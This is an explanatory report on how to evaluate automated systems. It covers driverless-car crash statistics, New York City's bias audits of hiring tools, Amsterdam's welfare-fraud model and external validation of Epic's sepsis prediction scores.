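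Waymo gives an example of how mismatched units can distort a comparison of crash rates. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A driverless car that crashes after 100 miles has the same record as either driver, but an analyst who compared its rate with one crash per 200 miles would conclude that it was twice as dangerous.

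Crash counts also include other people's mistakes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymos 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars, which is evidence against the suspicion that Waymos brake in ways that surprise people.

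Crash counts can miss some harms. Understanding AI describes a Waymo that drove onto a San Francisco freeway by mistake and stopped in a lane. An SUV trying to get round it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison with human drivers apparently would not include this crash, because it excludes freeways and crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. Police records of human drivers also leave out untouched vehicles, so the comparison is fair, but it misses one way an overcautious car can hurt people.

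#### Testing scenarios

Testers can create dangerous situations in simulation or on a track instead of waiting for them to arise. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe both ways. It had only 6 of the 14 driving competencies they looked for. It crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The tests also uncovered previously unknown unsafe situations.

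Testers can reject a system this poor without driving billions of miles. Approving a good one is harder, because they have to know how often each scenario occurs to convert scenario results into a crash rate. A car that fails one scenario in ten is very dangerous if that scenario is a left turn across traffic, and much less so if it is a rarer one, such as a fallen tree.

The choice of scenarios also affects which failures a test can find. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in place of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about human mistakes, but a library of human crashes will contain few cases of a car stopping on a freeway because of a routing error.

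### Where thresholds come from

A threshold can come from the law, human performance, sector custom or the consequences of errors. The law takes precedence where it sets a clear threshold, but it often doesn't. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted its rules for driverless cars on 24 June. The cars must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News (2026). Manufacturers must support their claims with virtual, track and road tests and present them in a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). In March, one of the officials leading the work told delegates that the drafts relied more on the safety case and on monitoring than on pass/fail criteria, according to a session report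 from GlobalAutoRegs. Manufacturers therefore still have to choose the numbers and defend their choices.

#### Human performance

Comparing a system with people makes most sense when people did the job before, and the result depends on which people are chosen. Waymo's published figures compare its cars with all drivers in the same areas, and TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety study* (2026) notes that this average includes impaired drivers. For some of its pre-release testing, Waymo uses a harder standard, an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard. It can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive while unimpaired and attentive. Beating the average driver is good evidence of a public benefit, but it doesn't by itself show that a car meets the UN's "competent" standard.

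The threshold also varies by place and time. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 0.39 serious-injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. A car with a rate of 0.2 would be about twice as safe as human drivers in San Francisco and half as safe as those in Phoenix. Kalra and Paddock point out that the American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that was safer than human drivers in 1994 might not have been in 2013.

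The bank can use a *non-inferiority* test to compare the assistant's notes with those of unaided employees. The test checks whether the assistant is worse by no more than a stated margin, so the bank needn't show that it is better. If employees leave out something important in 4% of notes, and the bank will accept up to 2 percentage points more, it needs about 1,200 notes of each kind for an 80% chance of showing that an equally good assistant is within the margin. The margin is itself a threshold that the bank has to justify. Audits in hiring usually compare groups of applicants instead, using a measure called the impact ratio.

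#### Sector custom

Conventional thresholds make results comparable and avoid disputes, but people may keep using them after forgetting the reasons for them. Most researchers use 95% or 99% confidence. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% for vehicle components. At that level, their 275-million-mile requirement would fall to about 64 million. A company that described both results as "statistically demonstrated" would be using the same words for very different evidence. If many auditors adopted the Eticas bands, their grades would be easier to compare, but the 60% line would be no better justified.

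#### The cost of errors

For small, frequent and reversible harms, the bank can work out a threshold from costs. Suppose the assistant saves 20p of staff time per call, and a wrong fee costs £30 on average in refunds, complaints and inconvenience. The assistant breaks even if it adds one wrong fee per 150 calls. If about 450 calls produced no wrong fees, the bank could be 95% confident that the rate is lower than that.

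Costs can also determine when the assistant should refer a case to an employee. If it costs 10p for an employee to check a phone number and a wrong number costs £5 on average, the assistant should flag any number with more than a 2% chance of being wrong. This works only if employees keep making the checks, and in hospitals the burden of frequent alerts can undo the benefit.

This method can let the bank gain at the customer's expense. The bank saves the 20p, while the customer pays the wrong fee and may never notice. A threshold that minimises the total cost could leave customers worse off, so the bank should calculate its own costs and its customers' costs separately. It also should not weigh a break-in against seconds of staff time. It would do better to have ordinary software block the account screen until the identity check is complete, and then test the block.

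Waymo cites a RAND study which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones. The argument is strong if the cars are in fact slightly safer, but Kalra and Paddock's calculations show that a small advantage in deaths is the hardest kind to prove. Regulators who accept the argument may therefore have to rely on injury rates, simulations and close monitoring after release.

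### When no threshold is defensible

Sometimes none of the four sources gives a good answer. Suppose the bank has never checked how often its employees fail to record that a customer is in financial trouble, so it has no human rate for comparison. It also has no legal number or custom to follow, and only a vague idea of the cost. It might be tempted to measure the assistant first, find 85%, and then declare that the requirement was 80%.

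Palia and colleagues advise against inventing a threshold from a score in this way. They propose that each evaluation report link one claim about one version of a product to one decision, and state which uncertainty remains and who has accepted it. They would also accept "insufficient evidence" as a result.

An honest entry for the bank would give the 85% and its interval of 77% to 91%, and would state that nobody knows how well employees do without the assistant. The bank could then keep the assistant's draft but require employees to answer a separate question at the end of each call about whether the customer mentioned money trouble. Meanwhile, it could check a random sample of recordings from employees with and without the assistant. In a few months it would have a rate for unaided employees for comparison.

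The bank can also compare versions without setting an absolute standard. If the old version recorded 85% of mentions of money trouble and an update recorded 70% of the same mentions, the bank shouldn't install the update. This guards against decline, but it doesn't justify keeping an assistant that was bad to begin with.

Monitoring after launch will produce the missing numbers only if somebody records both how often the system is used and how often it fails. Driverless car companies must report crashes to the US government, but IIHS found that only Waymo volunteered its driverless mileage. Cruise and Zoox also reported crashes, but nobody could calculate their crash rates without their mileage. The bank should count all its calls from the first day, including those that nobody complains about.

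## Auditing hiring and welfare systems for unequal treatment

A bank can roughly estimate the cost of a wrong fee, but an employer has no similar figure for rejecting a good applicant because she is a woman. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021 and began enforcing on 5 July 2023, instead made employers compare how different groups of applicants fare. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

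### Who has to audit what

The duty falls on the employer or employment agency that uses the tool, although most employers lease their tools from vendors. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the detailed requirements. An independent auditor must do the calculations, and an employer may not use a tool if its last bias audit was more than a year ago.

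New York's law covers a hiring tool if the employer relies only on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. For example, an employer that combines a tool's score with years of experience and a written test needs an audit if the weights are 40, 30 and 30, but not if they are 33, 34 and 33. The EU AI Act, as the Commission reads it, keeps hiring software in the high-risk class whatever the recruiter does with the output. New York's rule also leaves out software that only transcribes or translates text, so a simple CV parser is exempt there too.

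The auditor must normally use *historical data*, the records of the tool's real use on applicants. Employers may pool their records, and an employer may rely on the pool if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. *Test data*, meaning any other data, is allowed only when there are too few historical records for a "statistically significant" audit, a phrase the rule doesn't define.

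### The impact ratio

For a tool that selects or rejects people, the auditor first calculates each group's *selection rate*, the share of its applicants who move forward. The *impact ratio* is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The auditor calculates both figures for the two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and the fourteen combinations of sex with race or ethnicity.

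Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 60 of the men and 21 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.21 / 0.30, or 0.70.

American employment lawyers would notice that figure because of the *four-fifths rule*. Federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of *adverse impact*, meaning that a selection method disadvantages one group, whether or not anyone intended it. The threshold is only a rule of thumb, and in this example three more women would have brought the ratio to exactly 0.80.

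The gap could also be chance. If the tool really selected men and women at the same rate, the best estimate of that rate would be 81 out of 300, or 27%. The standard error of the difference between the groups would then be:

√(0.27 × 0.73 × (1/200 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.054

The observed gap of 0.09 is about 1.66 standard errors, below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. A tool that treated the sexes alike would produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, about one time in ten.

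The lack of a statistically significant gap doesn't show that the tool treats men and women equally. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of women's selection rate to men's runs from about 0.45 to 1.08, so the data are consistent both with a tool that selects women at less than half the men's rate and with one that slightly favours them. If the employer hires again and gets the same rates from 400 men and 200 women, the gap will be a significant 2.3 standard errors, even though the tool hasn't changed.

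A large employer can pass the four-fifths rule despite a statistically significant gap. If it has 10,000 applicants of each sex and selects 30% of the men and 27% of the women, the ratio is 0.90, but the gap is 4.7 standard errors and 300 fewer women are selected than would be at the men's rate. Under the federal guidelines behind the rule, a smaller gap may still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers.

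The impact ratio is also lenient when most applicants pass. If a tool passes 95% of men and 80% of women, the ratio is 0.84, yet the tool rejects women four times as often as men.

#### What an employer must do with a 0.70

Local Law 144 requires an employer to publish the audit results before using the tool. The employment section of its website must show the date of the audit, a summary of the results and the date the employer begins using the tool. The summary covers the source of the data, the number of applicants in each category, their rates and ratios, and the number of people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. The employer must keep this information posted for at least six months after it last uses the tool.

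The employer must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a right to opt out, but the rule states that employers need not offer an alternative process.

After that the employer can carry on as before. The law sets no minimum ratio, requires no significance test and prescribes no remedy. The National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* reports that, under the city's published guidance, employers need not act on the results. The law does not cover age or disability, and an auditor can comply with it without checking whether the tool picks people who can do the job well.

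Not setting a pass mark has some merit. A pass mark of 0.8 would fail the employer with 300 applicants on weak evidence and pass the one with 20,000. Published figures were meant to let applicants avoid bad tools and push employers towards better ones, while ordinary discrimination law dealt with the worst cases. That requires applicants to find the figures and somebody to act on them.

In the example, a sensible auditor would report the ratio, the interval and the significance test together, then find out where the nine "missing" women dropped out. If most of them had a gap in their employment history, the employer could investigate that pattern without waiting for another season of data.

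### Tools that give scores

Many hiring tools only score applicants, and the employer chooses the cutoff. For these tools, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates each group's *scoring rate*, the share of its members who score above that median. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

The city's hypothetical example is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". The scoring rate, meaning the share of applicants who score above the median, is 54.3% among 92 men and 44.7% among 76 women, a ratio of 0.82. The gap between white and Hispanic applicants is larger, with rates of 37.5% and 64.2%, a ratio of 0.58. The example illustrates the arithmetic, and the rule attaches no consequence to the results.

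Comparing groups at the median can be misleading because employers rarely interview exactly half of their applicants. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) constructed cases in which the official ratio looks perfect but the groups fare very differently. In one, two groups both average 50 points, with standard deviations of 6 and 14. Half of each group scores above the median, so the ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews everyone above 60, about 5% of the first group and 24% of the second get interviews, a ratio of 0.20. If the employer instead uses a cutoff of 40 to screen out weak candidates, the second group does worse.

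They then looked at a real recruitment company that had trained ten models to score people from 0 to 100 and passed those above 50. Checking each model for gender and ethnicity gave 20 comparisons, using data on 77,460 candidates. In 16 of these comparisons, the official measure, which uses the median score, gave the same verdict under the four-fifths rule as the company's actual cut-off. In three of the other four, the median missed a problem that appeared at the cut-off, an error in the employer's favour.

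Filippi and colleagues, who work for the audit company Holistic AI, suggest two replacements. One is the average impact ratio over every possible cut-off, and the other is the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. Both would catch the case above, but they also count cut-offs that nobody would use. An employer that interviews the top 5% shouldn't get credit for fairness among the bottom half. Where the auditor knows the real cut-off, the simplest fix is to use it. The median has a practical advantage for vendors' pooled audits, in which dozens of employers may use different cut-offs, though a pooled figure then describes none of them very well.

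### Small groups and missing people

An auditor may leave a category out of the ratio calculations if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The city added this exception after comments on its drafts, and its first worked example shows a possible reason for it, which is that one selection can change a small category's ratio a lot. The tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

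This exclusion leaves the smallest groups out of the published impact ratios. In the reports collected for *Null Compliance*, employers omitted 20% of impact ratios for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) recommends that the city drop the exclusion, because it lets auditors skip people the law was meant to protect. I think the paper is right about the harm, but a ratio calculated from 17 people wouldn't protect them much either. The rule already requires employers to publish the counts and rates of any group they exclude, so readers can calculate the ratios themselves. Combining several years of data for small groups would help more, provided that the tool had not changed much in between.

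Missing data is a bigger problem, because it affects every group. Employers often don't know an applicant's race or sex, and the ratios exclude those applicants. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers every audit the researchers could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports. In 83% of the audits, the employer lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several it lacked this information for most of them.

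They also calculated how much the missing data could change the results. For each group, they assumed that all the applicants whose group was unknown belonged to it, and that the tool had selected either none or all of them. In the earlier example, suppose another 30 applicants hadn't given their sex. If all were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 21 out of 130, or 16%. If it selected them all, the rate would be 51 out of 130, or 39%. With the men's rate held at 30%, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.54 to 1.31.

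If all the applicants whose group is unknown came from a single group, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that this assumption is extreme. When they instead assigned the unknown applicants to groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. That is still high enough to leave a published ratio of 0.85 uncertain when the group is unknown for a large share of applicants.

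### What employers published

*Null Compliance* had 155 Cornell University students act as job seekers in October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began. The students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers had drawn the list mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it leaned towards professional jobs. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, including two reports that came to light when the researchers wrote to the employers. The 267 employers with New York jobs open at the time accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

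The figures can't show whether the 95% of employers without a report were breaking the law. An employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool is outside the law's definition, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have posted the report somewhere the students didn't look. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't identify those that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and another said it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs in order to comply.

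Regulators commonly let companies judge whether a rule applies to them, but here nobody outside the company can check that judgment. In the EU, a provider that exempts a listed system must at least register it.

The reports that did appear looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In a larger, later collection, Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two figures differ mostly because the first is a share of ratios and the second is a share of audits. One audit may contain more than 20 ratios, so a small share of low ratios can be spread over a large share of audits. None of the low ratios in the later collection came from comparing men and women alone.

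There is also reason to think that employers held back bad results. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, possibly most, violate the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. *Null Compliance* notes that its data can't prove selective publication. But employers have an obvious incentive to withhold bad results, because the city's fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, while a published ratio of 0.70 could become evidence in a discrimination case.

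Some of the published audits would be of little use even if every employer had complied. About 16% of the reports used test data. In one, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and in another every group had the same selection rate. Neither result is evidence of how the tool treats real people. Several employers posted apparently identical results for HireVue tools, presumably from a shared analysis, and readers could not tell how much of the data came from each employer. In 62% of audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not identify which jobs the tool was used for. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

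Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, whose company Eticas also sells these audits, note that auditors normally work from data that the employer or vendor supplies. They suggest that regulators pick a small random share of audited systems and rerun them with the developers and auditors present, much as tax authorities examine some returns closely. This would be cheap and would make submitting false data riskier.

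### Enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. The city department responsible for enforcement had checked 32 companies' published bias audits and found one instance of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

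The 17 are potential violations, and the Comptroller doesn't decide whether a company broke the law. But all 32 companies had published something, so they were probably among the more conscientious employers in the city. This kind of check can't find an employer that published nothing.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find those. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% went to the wrong place, DLA Piper reports. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Even if the helpline worked, applicants who don't know that software rejected them wouldn't know to complain.

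The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources for a broader approach. It fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and part of another, and promised better complaint handling, closer reviews of bias audits and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violators without complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Those refusals leave the main gap open because complaints don't reach the silent employers.

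The department has since become more aggressive overall. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a larger budget, and a Research and Analytics Division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. The department has also warned companies about algorithms that harm workers. The cases the law firm highlights, including a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash, are about delivery workers' pay. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they published in 2025. The new division could easily recalculate the ratios in every published audit, so the department now has less excuse for missing errors of that kind. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

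### How states chose differently

Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has treated an employer's use of AI in employment decisions as a civil rights violation if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, as the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains. Employers may not use zip codes as a stand-in for protected characteristics, and they must tell employees that they use AI. Unlike New York City, Illinois doesn't require an audit. An employer with a ratio of 0.70 and no audit may never know about it, but can be held liable if somebody sues and proves the effect.

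New York State now gives the city's published numbers similar legal weight. In December 2025 it wrote into its human rights law that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effect, even without intent. An employer whose tool has such an effect must show that the tool is job-related and necessary for the business, and that a less discriminatory practice would not meet the same need. By contrast, an April 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, so there is less reason to expect federal enforcers to follow up on bad ratios than when the city passed its law.

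Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required companies to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and to carry out impact assessments of high-risk systems. In May 2026 the state replaced it with an act on automated decision-making that focuses on the individual. According to Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026), an employer must give notice before using a covered tool. After an adverse decision, it has 30 days to explain in plain language what the tool contributed. On request, it must let the person correct their data and get a meaningful human review. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but in a case brought by the AI company xAI, a federal court has stayed enforcement until it decides on xAI's request for an injunction. That decision has to wait for the final rules.

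| | Main duty on an employer | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Commission a yearly audit and publish the ratios | Nothing obliges the employer to act on a bad ratio |
| Illinois | Avoid discriminatory effects, and give notice | Nobody may have measured the effect |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Explain adverse decisions, correct data, offer human review | Patterns that appear only when many decisions are compared |

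Unlike an impact ratio, Colorado's approach would help an applicant whose CV the software had misread. But a woman rejected by the tool in the earlier example could receive an accurate explanation of her own case and still not know that the tool picked 30% of the men and 21% of the women. Unequal treatment of a group shows up only when someone counts the outcomes for each group. Connecticut's 2026 law gives employers a reason to do this. Under the law, using an automated tool is no defence to a discrimination claim, but a court may consider evidence that the employer tested for bias.

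### Equal in what sense?

All the American numbers so far measure what Filippi and colleagues call *equality of outcome*, which a tool satisfies when it selects each group at the same rate. *Equality of opportunity* instead requires the tool to perform equally well for each group, for example by finding the same share of the qualified people in each.

The two measures can give different results for the same tool. In the example of 60 men and 21 women selected, suppose that 80 of the 200 men and 28 of the 100 women were qualified, and that the tool picked only qualified people. It then selected 75% of the qualified people in each group, so the second measure shows no disparity, while the impact ratio is still 0.70. If 40 of the women had been qualified, the same proportion as among the men, the tool would have selected only 53% of them, but the published audit would be identical.

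Despite this apparently strong argument for the second measure, an auditor can't calculate it without knowing who was qualified. Employers know how well the people they hired performed, but almost nothing about those they rejected. If they use managers' past ratings instead, and the managers underrated women, the tool will look fair because the ratings share its bias. The impact ratio needs only counts, which is a large part of its appeal to regulators. I would use it as an initial screen. A low ratio should prompt an inquiry into qualifications, but a high one doesn't show that the tool judges anyone well.

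### Amsterdam's welfare model

A welfare office can do better, because an investigation eventually shows whether a suspicion was justified. Amsterdam tried to use these findings to build a fair model. MIT Technology Review, the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw described the attempt in a joint investigation published in June 2025.

The model, called Smart Check, screened new welfare applications and flagged those that seemed to need investigation. The city had reason to be careful, since Dutch authorities had caused a national scandal by wrongly accusing thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. It chose a type of model whose workings people could inspect, left out nationality, gender and age, and consulted outside experts. It also consulted a council that represents benefit recipients, which objected to the project.

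The city also had to choose how to measure unequal treatment. It aimed to give honest applicants from different backgrounds a similar risk of being wrongly investigated. This test differs from the impact ratio, and a hypothetical example shows why it isn't the only reasonable one. Suppose two groups each submit 1,000 applications, of which 100 in the first group and 200 in the second have a real problem. The model catches half of the problems in each group and wrongly flags 10% of the sound applications in each.

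| | First group | Second group |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rightly flagged | 50 | 100 |
| Wrongly flagged | 90 | 80 |
| All flagged | 140 (14%) | 180 (18%) |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 64% | 44% |

An honest applicant has the same 10% chance of being wrongly flagged in either group. But the model flags the second group more often, and its flags in the first group are more likely to be mistakes. When the underlying rates differ, no imperfect model can equalize all three figures. The city had to decide which inequality mattered most, and prioritizing the burden on innocent people is defensible because the system's mistakes put them under investigation.

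Although the model did not use nationality, early tests showed that it wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens, presumably because other facts about them served as proxies. To correct this, the designers *reweighted* the training data, making some past cases count more than others as the model learned. This narrowed the gap on the old data, and the model was ready by the standards of most audits.

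When the city then ran the model on live applications, the bias came back in the other direction, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more people than the caseworkers did without being better at finding the applications that deserved a closer look. The city abandoned the project.

One likely reason for the reversal is that the designers had balanced the model on the outcomes of past investigations. Caseworkers had chosen those cases, so they were not representative of all applicants, and a correction that fits them can overshoot on a new population. An annual audit of historical data, such as New York requires, would have found the problem only after a year of wrongful investigations. Amsterdam found it within a short trial because it counted mistakes separately for each group while caseworkers still handled applications as usual, and because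 it had not committed to keeping the model.

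## Auditing medical AI for clinical error

Amsterdam found the flaw in its welfare model early because caseworkers kept deciding cases as usual while the model ran on live applications. Hospitals call this method *silent running*. It is the third of five stages of evaluation a medical tool can go through, and each stage can expose errors that the earlier ones miss.

| Stage | What happens | What it can show | What it cannot show |
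|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective accuracy | The developer runs the tool on past records | Whether the tool separates ill from well patients in those records | How it does on other hospitals' patients |
| External validation | Researchers run it on another hospital's patients | Whether the accuracy carries over to that hospital | What staff would do with the output |
| Silent running | The tool scores current patients, but staff don't see the scores | Accuracy on live data, and the number of alerts to expect | Whether anyone benefits |
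| Trial of effect on care | Researchers compare care with and without the tool, ideally at random | Whether the tool changes treatment or health | Rare harms, unless the trial is huge |
| Surveillance after release | Manufacturers, hospitals and regulators collect reports of problems | Rare failures and changes over time | Failures that nobody notices |

### What an alert is worth

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, and 50 of them have sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can be fatal. A warning tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It flags 40 of the 50 ill patients and misses 10. It also flags 10% of the other 950, which is 95 people. Staff get 135 alerts, of which 40 are right, or 30%. This share is the tool's *positive predictive value*, and it depends heavily on how common the illness is:

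| Patients with sepsis per 1,000 | Right alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% |

Developers often quote the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the tool gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen well one. A perfect tool scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The AUROC doesn't depend on how common the illness is, so a hospital can't work out from it how many false alarms its nurses will face.

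### A sepsis score outside its maker's data

In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a sepsis score that hundreds of American hospitals adopted. The software scored each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. University of Michigan researchers tested it on 38,455 stays at their own hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) and found an AUROC of 0.63. The score missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), although it flagged 18% of all stays. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received timely antibiotics, so staff would have had to review about 38 flagged stays to find one such patient.

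Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, two design choices explain most of the gap. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and discarded any score that came after a clinician had intervened. A warning that arrives after the doctor has ordered treatment can look accurate but is too late to help. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, because the two sides defined sepsis differently.

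Other hospitals got very different results with the same sepsis score. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites outside validations with AUROCs from 0.47 (worse than chance) to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) found that Epic's prediction tools in general did worse in outside studies than in the company's own figures, and that their results varied widely.

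In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can retrain on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions across 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The new version sent the alerts while the old one scored the same patients in the background. The new version did better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

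Despite the improvement, roughly three-quarters or more of the flagged patients still did not have sepsis. The burden looks heavier when the auditor counts alerts instead of patients, because one patient can trigger many. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would considerably reduce the number of alerts but would not make the remaining ones more accurate.

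### When the answer key is wrong

Every accuracy figure compares a tool with a *reference standard*, the method used to decide who was really ill, and sepsis has several. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model silently at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States, and scored the same predictions against three definitions of sepsis.

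| Definition | Main use | Patients with sepsis, of 198,494 visits | AUROC |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The model was the same in all three rows, so a vendor who chose the definition after seeing the results could raise the reported AUROC by almost 0.1 without improving the model. Sepsis-3 did not give the highest AUROC, but alerts were right most often under it, partly because it counts the most patients as ill. Even under Sepsis-3, at a threshold that caught 82% of cases, the model flagged 21% of visits, and only 11% of those involved sepsis.

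Sepsis-3, as both research teams applied it, relies on doctors having ordered tests for infection and given antibiotics. If 50 patients have sepsis and doctors overlook 10 of them, the reference standard will contain only 40 cases. If the tool flags eight of the overlooked patients, the audit will record eight false alarms, although those alerts could have been the most useful.

A live system can also make its own predictions look correct. A doctor who sees an alert may order tests and antibiotics as a precaution, and the patient may then meet the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues collected their data after the new alerts had gone live, so they checked whether the recorded rate of sepsis had risen at any of the hospitals. It had not, and the hospitals had already been using the older alerts, so a large distortion is unlikely. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the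 scores from clinicians.

Even when its scores are hidden from doctors, a model can learn what they suspect from the patient's record. When Dutta and colleagues kept only the scores from before an order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 did not fall. When they kept only those from before the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis, it fell from 0.89 to 0.75. They conclude that the model still performed well before clinicians recognised sepsis, but the lactate result is hard to reconcile with that. An auditor could ask for this comparison for any warning tool. The auditor could also have two doctors independently review a random sample of charts, including those of patients with no alert and no treatment, to estimate how many cases the reference standard misses.

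### Different hospitals and different patients

Wong and colleagues set a separate threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of cases at every one. This shows that one hospital's settings are a poor guide to another's.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
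| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who have sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would miss many more sepsis cases. MetroHealth has the best AUROC, but its flags are right less often than Oregon's because far fewer of its patients have sepsis. The model did worse at the two sites that consist only of large specialist centres, where patients are more complicated and sepsis tends to begin later in the stay. Dutta and colleagues found a similar pattern inside one health system, where the AUROC for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

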